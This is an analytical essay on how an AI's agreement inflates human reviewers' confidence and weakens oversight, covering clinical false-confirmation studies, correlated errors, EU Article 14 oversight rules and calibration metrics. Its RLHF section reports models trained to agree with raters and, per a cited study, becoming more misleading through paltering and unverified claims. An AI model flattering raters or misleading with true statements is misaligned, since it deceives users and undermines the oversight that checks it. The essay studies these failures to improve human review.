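People look for more information when they are unsure. Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021), in *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, had 24 participants judge which of two boxes contained more dots and rate their confidence. Participants gained 5 points for a right answer and lost 5 for a wrong one. In half the blocks, they could give up 1 point to see an advisor's opinion after their first judgment. They chose to see it about 80% of the time when they were least confident and never when they were most confident. Their confidence predicted whether they asked for advice, but the difficulty of the comparison did not.

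This was a sensible way to spend points. The advisor was right about 80% of the time, so following it would gain a participant who was 60% sure an average of 2 points, and its opinion cost 1 point. A participant who was 75% sure would gain only half a point, so the opinion was worth buying only for those less than 70% sure. Someone who should be 60% sure but feels 75% sure will skip it and miss an average net gain of 1 point.

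Confidence was far from the only influence, since individual participants bought advice on anywhere from 1% to 79% of trials. But other experiments also found a link between confidence and what people did next. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, people asked to see a display again less often in conditions where they were more confident, even after controlling for accuracy and speed. *Confidence Is the Bridge between Multi-stage Decisions* cites experiments in which confidence influenced whether people postponed a decision or took a small, certain reward instead of betting on their answer, a laboratory version of abstaining.

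*Thinking without knowing* describes a study outside the laboratory in which people who felt they knew more about buying a home were less likely to use an educational website about mortgages, and spent less time on it when they did. Some of them may really have known more and needed the website less.

To test whether unwarranted confidence reduces checking, researchers have to raise people's confidence without raising their knowledge to match. An experiment in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* comes close to this. Participants worked through disease scenarios after being given either no relevant knowledge, a little, or a larger amount. Those given a little asked for further information 15 percentage points less often than those given none, and 22 points less often than those given more. Knowledge can't explain this, because the best-informed group did not ask significantly less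 often than the group given none. Still, *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* notes that little direct evidence exists on how overconfidence affects information seeking.

Confident people are also harder to correct. In Cohen and colleagues' study, students solving visual puzzles adopted the AI's answer far less often when they were confident in their own. In Pescetelli and colleagues' dots experiment, people tended to accept advice outright or ignore it rather than adjust their confidence in proportion. A reviewer who ignores a complaint in this way stays as sure as before.

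None of these experiments let people escalate a case to a supervisor. The closest equivalent is paying for an advisor's opinion.

### When checking less is right

A reviewer who checks less after agreement may be using time well. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worthwhile, using a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects. If a draft contains a fault, and a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it, then

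chance of finding the fault within V minutes = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Suppose a missed fault costs c minutes of work later, and repairing one that the reviewer finds costs R minutes. A reviewer who believes that the draft is faulty with probability q keeps the expected total cost lowest by checking for

V = κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R)

When the fault rate q is below q₀, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, checking for a fault takes 5 minutes, repairing one takes 10 minutes and missing one wastes ten hours, so q₀ is about 0.85%.

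With the same costs, a billing reviewer who is 70% confident that a change is sound, and therefore expects a fault 30% of the time, should check for about 18 minutes. At 90% confidence, 12 minutes is enough. The result depends on whether the reviewer has good grounds for the extra confidence:

| Reviewer's confidence | True share of faulty changes | Checking time | Faults missed per 100 changes |
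|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 18 minutes | 0.8 |
| 90%, justified | 10% | 12 minutes | 0.8 |
| 90%, unjustified | 30% | 12 minutes | 2.5 |

The reviewer saves six minutes whether the model's approval picks out safer changes or carries no information, so a record of the time spent would not distinguish the two cases. In the first case the reviewer misses no more faults than before, but in the second they miss three times as many. In general, underestimating the fault rate by some factor multiplies the number of missed faults by the same factor, as long as the reviewer still does some checking.

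The exact times depend on the reviewer searching at a steady rate. Even without that assumption, a reviewer who thinks faults are rarer never has reason to check for longer.

Lijo tested the prediction in a simulated review with a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The model checked 40 short draft financial briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, and could look up the original lines. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. Twelve of the drafts contained one wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true error rate of 30%, it looked something up in every draft and let no wrong figure through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

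The model followed its instructions correctly but relied on a false error rate of 3%. At that rate, skipping the checks would lose an expected 18 minutes, while looking up all nine figures would take 27. Across three versions of the test, the model corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it had opened a line that exposed the error. It missed 16 errors, all in reviews where it had opened no such line. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the 3% error rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

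Lijo reports a similar finding by Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) about language models that review code. Removing misleading information attached to a code change restored the models' ability to detect faults, but warning them about it did not.

The simulation varied what the reviewer believed about the drafter, not whether anyone agreed with the reviewer. It supports the claim that misplaced trust leads to missed errors, but the simulated reviewer had explicit numerical penalties for checking and for error, which human reviewers rarely have.

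### When an AI confirms a professional's mistake

In a doctoral thesis on clinicians and AI, Rikard Rosenbacke (2025) uses "false confirmation" for cases where the AI agrees with a clinician's wrong judgment. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong judgment after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all the errors in the study.

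Victor Rosenbacke's bachelor's thesis in economics, *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (2026), found the same pattern in a larger analysis of 4,905 decisions by dermatologists. They seldom revised a diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, whether or not the diagnosis was right, but often did when the AI disagreed. Even the most accurate quarter of the dermatologists did not reliably notice when they and the AI had made the same mistake.

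Neither result shows that agreement stopped anyone from finding an error. A dermatologist who has just made a mistake usually doesn't know it and might have kept the diagnosis after a second look without AI. If people corrected 1% of their errors after the AI agreed, agreement reduced corrections only if they would have corrected more than 1% unaided. For example, if they would have corrected 10%, the loss is 9 percentage points. Measuring this loss requires a group that takes a second look without advice, as in a properly controlled judge-advisor experiment.

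Rosbach and colleagues studied false confirmation in pathology. Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's figure on the screen. The main analysis used estimates that were off by more than five percentage points both times. When the AI had made a similar error, the experts' average confidence was 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24 when its figure was far from their first estimate. The AI's figure also had more weight in their final answer when the errors were similar (0.60 against 0.43).

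This is some of the most direct evidence that experts feel surer of a mistake when an AI shares it, but it has several weaknesses. The researchers did not test whether the difference in confidence was statistically significant. They also used a real AI system, so they could not randomize when it agreed. Clearer images may have both made people more confident and brought their estimates closer to the AI's. And when two estimates are close, it is hard to tell which one influenced the final answer.

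*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the same experiment, reports that the AI improved accuracy overall, although wrong advice sometimes led experts to abandon a correct estimate. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. Some of that confidence may have come from the AI, though a correlation can't establish this.

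Agreement has a similar effect on psychologists and other mental health workers. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave professionals and psychology students descriptions of patients along with recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted the system more, and were more likely to accept its recommendation, when it matched their own diagnosis. The greater acceptance is unsurprising, since they already agreed with the advice. The rise in trust matters more because it could lead someone to check the system's next recommendation less carefully.

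In its guidance for health workers, Health Education England warns that clinicians may accept AI output uncritically when it matches their intuition. It calls this a form of confirmation bias and says it can give "inappropriate reassurance".

These studies of professionals measured answers, trust and confidence, but not how long people looked or which evidence they consulted. The claim that AI agreement makes professionals check less is therefore an inference from separate experiments, which found that agreement raises confidence and that confident people seek less information. The inference is reasonable, but none of these studies tested both steps in one group of working professionals.

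### Defects that both the person and the AI miss

The possible cost is easy to calculate. Suppose an AI misses 10% of defects and a person misses 20%. If the two check independently, and someone fixes every defect that either of them finds, they miss 2% together:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

Now suppose the person sees the AI's all-clear before checking and, reassured, misses half of the defects that the AI missed. Together they miss 5%:

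0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

Out of 1,000 defects, 50 get through instead of 20. The human and the AI together still do better than the AI alone, which would miss 100, so an organization that adds a human reviewer will see an improvement. But if it assumed the two checks were independent, it will have two and a half times as many undetected defects as it planned for.

The size of the loss depends on who checks first. If the person judges first and the AI then checks independently, together they miss only 2% of defects, and false confirmation can only prevent a second look that might have caught some of those. The danger in this order is that the AI may copy the person's verdict. If it does so half the time, it misses 55% of the defects that the person missed, rather than 10%.

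| Arrangement | Defects that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent checks | 2% |
| AI first, and its all-clear makes the person miss half of what it missed | 5% |
| AI first, and the person approves everything it clears | 10% |
| Person first, and the AI copies the person half the time | 11% |

Even without any influence, the two will miss more than 2% together if the same defects are hard for both. How often this happens varies by task. In a pilot with 30 mammograms, *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* found that the AI did poorly on seven cases and most radiologists on six, with one case in common. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 1.4 cases, so there was no sign of shared weaknesses, although 30 cases are too few to rule them out. Hiding the AI's verdict until the person has judged can prevent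 influence, but both may still miss the same defects if they share a weakness.

When an AI's errors differ from people's, adding its reading to theirs can be very useful. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports a trial in which two radiologists found 105 cancers and the AI found ten more. If the AI had replaced one of the radiologists, it and the remaining radiologist would have missed four or five of those 115. The total excludes any cancers that all three readings missed.

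Many evaluations of medical AI don't fully check the cases on which doctors and the AI agree. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI programs looked for bleeding in 3,902 brain scans. All five readings were negative for 3,517 scans, and the researchers re-examined only the other 385. They confirmed 176 bleeds, including eight that both radiologists had missed and at least one program had caught. If one in 500 of the unanimous negatives contained a bleed, all five readings would have missed about seven more. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* reports who was right in 319 disagreements between consultants and an AI, but not whether they were right in the 84% of readings on which they agreed.

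The same problem arises in a debate about second opinions in medicine. According to *AI and XAI second opinion*, Kempt and Nagel would accept an AI's second opinion unless it differs significantly from the physician's, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. In the example where the person and AI together miss 5% of defects, consulting a colleague only when they disagree would still leave 5% missed, because the person and AI agreed on those cases. A colleague who checked every case independently and also missed 20% of defects would reduce the share missed to 1%, but would have to repeat all the work. Which policy is better depends on how common false confirmations are, and evaluations that examine only disagreements can't measure that.

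Radiologists do not accept everything an AI clears. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 cases in which at least five of seven radiologists contradicted the software. The radiologists were right in 76 of these cases, including 52 in which the software had missed a fracture. So experts can catch many of an AI's omissions, at least when the fracture is clear enough for most of them to see. The analysis doesn't show how often they missed the same fracture as the software. The AI's help also raised a measure of the radiologists' agreement on each examination from 0.52 to 0.74. The increase may reflect better readings, but if some of it comes from following the same software, a second radiologist adds less protection than before.

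### Raters who train the model

Human checking also shapes the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and choose the one they think is better. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. Rewarding a wrong answer therefore has a wider effect than missing one fault in a code review, because it encourages the model to give similar answers to everyone.

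Suppose a rater is wrong about 20% of questions, and a model can tell from the wording what the rater believes. A model that always agrees will get 100% approval while being right 80% of the time. A model that is always right will contradict the rater on 20% of questions. If the rater checks half of those answers and finds they are correct, the accurate model gets 90% approval, so training favors the sycophantic one.

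A rater who investigated every dispute would approve of both models 100% of the time, so training still wouldn't favor the accurate one. The accurate model gains an advantage only if the rater also checks answers that match their own opinion, which are the ones a confident rater is least likely to check.

Researchers have worried about this for several years. *One Bias After Another* (2026), on biases in the models that predict human ratings, cites a 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over an accurate one that admits uncertainty, because the confident answer seems more complete, and that training then teaches models to sound sure. The argument is based on earlier research, not a new experiment.

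*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested the effect of training directly by comparing a model before and after RLHF. Satisfaction ratings rose after training, with more than 80% of answers receiving the top rating, but the answers also became more misleading. In a set of shopping conversations, the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Paltering is hard to catch with spot checks because each statement is true, as with the billing model's three correct invoices. The experiment does not show whether raters' confidence caused the higher ratings, since people may also prefer such answers because they are pleasant to read.

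### Approving work that an AI wrote

Human review increasingly consists of approving what an AI produced, and one result that Lijo discusses shows how this can go wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues picked a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly and gave it to consultants. Those working without AI took 38 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 averaged 31 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. A third group, which had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, averaged 26 minutes and was right 60% of the time.

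This could come from people trusting the model too much and checking too little. Lijo points out that it could also come from people who judge the model correctly but have little to lose in an experiment. Telling participants the model's true error rate on the task could separate the two explanations.

Organizations sometimes ask a second AI to check the first, which gives the human approver another "yes" to rely on. Peer review at ICLR, a major AI conference, suggests that the second check may add little. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used a classification that labeled 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores, and were much higher than human scores on average. Having an AI rewrite a paper, without improving the research, raised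 its AI scores further.

The pattern suggests that AI reviewers share preferences that have little to do with what experts value. Human scores are an imperfect standard, though, because human reviewers disagree a lot too.

The same thing happens when people use several versions of one model. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the British parliament into 21 policy topics, using eight different setups. All eight agreed on about three quarters of the questions. Yet on 191 of those, roughly one in five, the topic they agreed on differed from the one human coders had assigned. An official who reviewed only the questions on which the setups disagreed would miss these 191.

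### Laws that require a human reviewer

Several governments require people to oversee AI systems that make or influence important decisions. The most detailed rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that they must stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific requirements.

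Article 14 does not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, the rules apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

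Being aware of overreliance may not be enough to prevent it. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a warning about sycophancy lowered people's trust in a chatbot without significantly reducing its influence on their beliefs. A rule about overreliance is also hard to apply to agreement, because a reviewer who approves a recommendation that matches their own opinion won't feel that they are relying on the system.

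For some uses of biometric identification, the act also requires two qualified people to verify each match separately. Suppose each would wrongly confirm a false match 20% of the time without knowing the AI's answer. Two independent checks would then let through 4% of false matches. But both people are verifying an identification the system has already made, so the rule doesn't separate their judgments from the AI's. If seeing that identification raises each person's error rate to 50%, they would let through 25% of false matches, even if they never spoke to each other.

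Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, argues, in Yorke's summary, that policies requiring human oversight often assume reviewers have abilities they haven't been shown to have. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept much of this criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and dividing the work between people who check individual outputs as they appear and people who study results over days or weeks and can have the system changed.

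Yorke's experiment shows that the share of outputs sent to a human can depend heavily on details that the law leaves open. A simple rule sent an output to a reviewer whenever a score extracted from the model fell below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs across the eight setups, which were about equally accurate. Yorke also examined 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and human oversight but do not consistently address errors that several systems share or how outputs reach a reviewer.

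The longer-term checks that Gaube and colleagues recommend could find errors that the reviewer and the AI both missed, if auditors include cases where the two agreed. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of agreed cases contain an error, auditors must examine about 300 of them and find no errors, according to a formula that Lijo uses.

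## How to measure calibration loss in human review

An audit of cases where a reviewer and an AI agreed can measure how often both were wrong, but not whether the reviewer was too confident. In these cases, it is also misleading to judge overconfidence by recording the reviewer's confidence and accuracy before and after the AI's advice and checking which rose more.

People almost never change an answer that someone has just confirmed. If the billing reviewer thinks a change is sound and the model agrees, the final answer will be the same as the first, and equally accurate. A finding that confidence rose and accuracy did not is therefore no evidence of overconfidence, because it would hold whether the advisor was perfect or tossed a coin.

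The right benchmark for a reviewer's confidence after an AI agrees is how often the reviewer is correct in those cases. Suppose the reviewer judges 200 changes, is 70% confident about each, and gets 140 right. An independent AI with 80% accuracy agrees on 124 changes, and the reviewer is right on 112 of those, or 90%. A second AI copies the reviewer half the time and otherwise judges independently with the same 80% accuracy. It agrees on 162 changes, and the reviewer is right on 126 of those, or 78%.

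Suppose the reviewer's confidence rises 18 points, to 88%, whenever either AI agrees, and no answer changes. That confidence is about 2 points too low with the independent AI and 10 points too high with the one that copies.

Comparing the gap between confidence and accuracy before and after the advice is also misleading if it covers only the agreed cases. Before the half-copying AI replied, the reviewer was 70% confident on the 162 changes and right on 78% of them. This looks like underconfidence, but the reviewer couldn't have known which answers the AI would confirm, and those answers were more likely to be right all along. Yorke shows how large this selection effect can be. Keeping only the parliamentary questions on which all eight AI setups agreed raised the main setup's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. The comparison therefore has to include the disputed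 cases as well.

### Why measures of reliance miss the problem

Much of the research on human-AI decisions avoids the trap by leaving agreed cases out. A typical measure, from *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), is

switch fraction = decisions switched to the AI's answer / decisions on which person and AI first disagreed

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains this restriction. When the person and the AI start with the same answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or already held that view. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also counts only initial disagreements. For data without initial answers, it estimates reliance by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group. If everyone in the control group agreed with the AI about a case, it sets reliance for that case to zero, because the advice had nothing to change.

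Counting only initial disagreements makes sense for measuring reliance, but it discards every case in which an AI confirmed a mistake. Other measures include those cases but mislabel them as overreliance. *Are You Really Sure?* points out that some counts ignore whether the person was right to begin with, so they include errors the person had already made. Suppose the reviewer ignores the half-copying AI and never changes an answer. The AI is wrong on 50 changes, and the reviewer had already made the same mistake on 36 of them. The reviewer overrelied on 72% of the AI's errors by the looser count and 0% by the count restricted to initial disagreements, but neither figure measures confidence.

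Existing experiments may already contain the data for a better analysis. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used a sequential design, in which people typically answer before they see the advice. If any of these also recorded confidence before and after the advice, researchers could reanalyze the cases where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. But 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices, so we would learn little about professional reviewers from them. Many also asked people how much they trusted the AI, but trust is a poor substitute for calibration because people may trust a system simply for agreeing with them.

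### Five measures of confidence

Write a person's confidence in an answer as f, a number from 0 to 1, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In these terms,

overconfidence gap = mean of f − mean of c

Suppose someone gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives 100 with 60% confidence and gets 70 right. Their average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%, so the gap between the two is zero, even though their confidence was off by 10 points in each set.

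Expected calibration error prevents this cancellation. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 60 to 70%, and compare confidence with accuracy in each:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |mean confidence in the bin − share right in the bin|

The calibration error is 10 points in the previous example. It doesn't show whether people were too confident or not confident enough, and its size depends on where researchers set the boundaries between confidence bins.

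The Brier score is the average squared error of the confidence reports:

Brier score = mean of (f − c)²

Lower is better. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain how to split it into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration term − resolution

outcome variance = A × (1 − A)

calibration term = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × (mean confidence in the bin − share right in the bin)²

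resolution = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × (share right in the bin − A)²

The outcome variance depends only on overall accuracy, A. The calibration term is zero when confidence matches accuracy in every bin. Resolution is high when the person's confidence levels separate answers that are usually right from answers that are often wrong. The total can therefore improve while calibration gets worse.

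The area under the type 2 ROC curve measures metacognitive sensitivity. To draw the curve, researchers plot the share of right answers above each confidence level against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

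This area does not measure the level of confidence. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. The area is 1, the best possible, even though the person is almost certain of every wrong answer. The area also tends to be larger on easier tasks, so a difference between two groups may only reflect a difference in skill.

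Meta-d′ corrects for skill. It builds on d′, a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart:

d′ = z(share of faulty changes flagged) − z(share of sound changes flagged)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who flags 70% of faulty changes and 30% of sound ones has a d′ of z(0.70) − z(0.30), which is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the reviewer's confidence ratings. If meta-d′ divided by d′ is 0.7, the reviewer has lost 30% of the available evidence when rating confidence.

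The method needs two-option questions and assumes that the evidence follows bell curves. If researchers compare confidence after the AI's advice with d′ from the answers before it, the ratio can exceed 1, because the AI has supplied information that the first answers lacked. The reviewer would then seem to have excellent self-knowledge because of the AI's information.

Psychologists often prefer the ROC area and meta-d′ because, in theory, a general tendency towards high or low confidence doesn't affect them. Fleming and Lau warn that this is an advantage only for researchers who want to exclude that tendency. Researchers studying AI agreement, however, need to detect an unwarranted general rise in confidence.

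To see how the measures differ, suppose the reviewer in the 200-case example switches to the AI's answer after every disagreement and is 63% confident in it, which matches how often that answer is right.

| Measure, all 200 changes | Before advice | After the independent AI | After the half-copying AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Mean confidence | 70% | 78.5% | 83.3% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 points | −1.5 | +8.3 |
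| Expected calibration error | 0 points | 1.5 | 8.3 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.143 | 0.193 |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.008 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Type 2 ROC area | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The half-copying AI improved the reviewer's accuracy, Brier score, resolution and ROC area. It also left the reviewer too confident, which shows up only in the gap, the expected calibration error and the calibration term. The calibration term is about 0.01 on the 162 agreed changes alone.

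The calibration term is squared, so a value of 0.01, which sounds tiny, corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. For comparison, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) had 300 novices judge how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer, before and after practicing with an AI that was right about 94% of the time. Their calibration terms started at about 0.06, a typical error of 25 points. In the group that had seen the AI's original, overly cautious probabilities, the term fell to about 0.04, or 20 points, when people later worked without the AI.

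That experiment also shows why it helps to split the Brier score. Resolution improved no more in this group than in the others, so people had probably become more cautious in general without getting better at telling which cells they should be certain about.

### How many cases a stable estimate needs

Small samples exaggerate calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated person gives 100 answers and they are spread over five bins, luck alone will produce a calibration term of about 0.01, as large as the one the half-copying AI caused. In the example, where all 162 agreed answers have the same confidence, luck contributes only about 0.001. Using more bins or splitting a small sample into agreed and disputed cases makes the problem worse. A comparison group of the same size, with the same bins, will have roughly the same inflation, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than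 either group's figure.

The simple gap is easier to estimate. With 162 agreed cases, the 95% margin of error on the reviewer's 10-point gap is about 6 points either way, which is small enough to show that the gap is real. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 740 agreed cases.

Measures of sensitivity need many answers from each person. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 of them on six existing datasets. With 50 trials per score, people's scores on odd and even trials correlated at only 0.42 on average. With 100 trials, the correlation rose to 0.86. Scores from different days agreed much less. Even with 400 trials, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ had a reliability of just 0.42 across days, while the reliability of average confidence stayed above 0.86 at every sample size. An organization could therefore learn which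 reviewers tend to be confident from far fewer answers than it would need to rank them by how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. If it only needs a group estimate, it can pool their answers with a hierarchical model such as *HMeta-d*.

Rahnev also found that artificially raising people's confidence ratings increased meta-d′ and the ROC area by about half a standard deviation, although in theory neither should change. Because agreement raises confidence, a study might report that an agreeable AI had made people better at judging when they were right, when it had only made them more confident.

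### An experiment that would isolate agreement

A study of calibration loss first has to record what people think without AI help. Participants would review a change, give a verdict and state from 0 to 100% how likely the verdict is to be right. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) used a scale of this kind and marked the confidence level that corresponds to a pure guess. Without that mark, people may report 20% confidence on a yes-or-no question, even though a guess would be right half the time.

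Confidence given as a percentage can still be hard to sort into bins. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) cites earlier research that found people's confidence falls into a few distinct levels. Many people round to the nearest 5 or 10%, so moving a bin's edge by one point can shift a large share of their answers into a different bin. The blood-cell study therefore calculated each score twice, counting answers on the boundary first in the lower bin and then in the upper one, and averaged the results.

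Payment can encourage honest reports. The blood-cell study offered a $4 bonus, and the chance of winning it was 1 minus the participant's Brier score. Someone who believes that an event has probability p and reports f can expect a squared error of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

This is lowest when f equals p, so reporting honestly gives the best chance of winning the prize. Because the prize is fixed, disliking financial risk gives people no reason to misreport. Bets like those Pescetelli and colleagues used are harder to interpret, since a cautious person may stake little on an answer they are sure of.

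After the first answer, software would randomly assign each case to concurring, dissenting or no advice. Researchers would need to choose the odds of concurring advice carefully. If it came equally often after right and wrong answers, agreement would carry no information, and people who treated it as evidence would be wrong only because of the design. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI. The AI assessed each car from photographs and from technical specifications, and its final advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. People still followed the advice more often when they saw the assessments agree, while seeing them disagree had no effect. The design isolates the effect of visible agreement, but it is less clear that people made a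 mistake, because sources that agree are usually more reliable.

It is better to set the odds of agreement separately for right and wrong first answers, as Pescetelli and Yeung did with their simulated advisors. To imitate the independent AI in the 200-case example, the software would agree with 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. For the half-copying AI, the figures would be 90% and 60%. The researchers then know how much confidence each advisor's agreement deserves. They could also tell half the participants how the advisor works. If those participants still trust the copied agreement too much, the reason can't be that they didn't know about the copying. Zonca and colleagues similarly compared people's use of advice with the best possible use on every trial, and found that people fell short even after learning how accurate and confident they and the advisor were.

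The same change should also be shown to some participants with advice that agrees with them and to others with advice that disagrees, so that easy cases aren't concentrated under one kind of advice. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design, in which 295 participants classified 80 faces as real or synthetic. Each face came with correct guidance for some participants and incorrect guidance for others. But participants saw the guidance before answering, so there is no way to tell whether it agreed with their own view.

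The no-advice group would take a second look and answer again. Researchers should compare this group with the group that received agreement, separately for right and wrong first answers, because the software made agreement more likely after right ones. Among wrong first answers, the comparison measures how much agreement raises confidence in mistakes and how many corrections it prevents. Raising confidence in mistakes is harmful, but it doesn't necessarily reflect an error in reasoning. A perfectly rational reviewer would become 90% sure of the 12 mistakes that the independent AI confirmed. To judge the reasoning, researchers have to pool the right and wrong answers and compare confidence after agreement with the share that are right.

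Participants would also need a way to act on their confidence. After the advice, they could run a test, open another file, ask a colleague or finish, while the software logged each step and the time it took. They should rate their confidence straight after the advice and again after checking. Accuracy can then rise even on cases where the AI agreed, because checking can lead participants to change their answers. The study could follow the same people from AI agreement through confidence and checking to missed faults.

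Such a study would have to be large, because the AI agrees with a wrong first answer in only a small share of cases. Reliably detecting a drop in the share of errors corrected, from 10% without advice to 1% after the AI agrees, takes about 100 wrong first answers in each group. If participants are right 70% of the time and a third of cases come without advice, the study would need about 2,500 reviews with the independent advisor and about 1,000 with the half-copying one. It would need more if each participant reviewed many changes, since one person's answers tend to be similar.

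### Measuring it in working review

An organization can borrow much of this design. For a random sample of changes, it could ask reviewers for a verdict and a confidence level before they see the AI's opinion. It could run the AI on every change but hide its opinion on, say, one in ten. Among changes where the AI's opinion matches the reviewer's first verdict, those with the opinion hidden form a fair comparison group because they differ from the rest only by chance. If the AI is normally given the reviewer's comments, it must be given them for the hidden cases too. Otherwise, the comparison group won't include agreement caused by the AI's sycophancy.

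Finding out who was right is harder. An organization can tell immediately if it uses seeded errors, which are faults it inserts on purpose. To study confirmation, it could run the AI on a batch of seeded changes, keep those that the AI wrongly approves, and give each one to several reviewers, only some of whom see the approval. The difference between the shares of faults the two groups catch measures how much the AI's agreement reduces detection of those faults.

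Seeded errors are a poor way to measure overall calibration because they raise the error rate. A reviewer who is rightly 99% confident in ordinary changes will look badly overconfident on a batch in which one change in ten has a seeded error. Seeded errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and someone has to remove them before they reach customers.

In ordinary cases, the correct answer is often known only later. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of doctors who order a culture to find out which antibiotics will work, but start treatment before the result comes back. If the record includes the doctor's confidence at the time, an evaluator can later score it against the laboratory result. For a billing reviewer, the later evidence is a complaint, a correction or a failed audit in the following months.

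Delayed outcomes are easy to collect without disturbing the work, but they are incomplete. A rejected change never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have worked. An approved change with a fault that no customer notices counts as a success, which makes reviewers look more accurate and less overconfident than they are.

Blind re-review fills some of these gaps. A second reviewer examines a random sample of finished cases without seeing the first reviewer's verdict or the AI's. The sample includes rejected changes and cases where the two agreed. It can also include extra cases of special interest, such as approvals with very high confidence, if the analysis weights them back to their true share of all cases.

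The second reviewer will miss some faults too. If they catch 80% of faults, raise no false alarms and find 8 faulty changes in 100 agreed approvals, the true number is probably about 10. The team can estimate the reviewer's catch rate by planting a few known faults among the approvals. The correction still fails for faults that everyone in the team tends to overlook, and an AI with the same blind spot will approve changes containing those faults.

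### Rare faults

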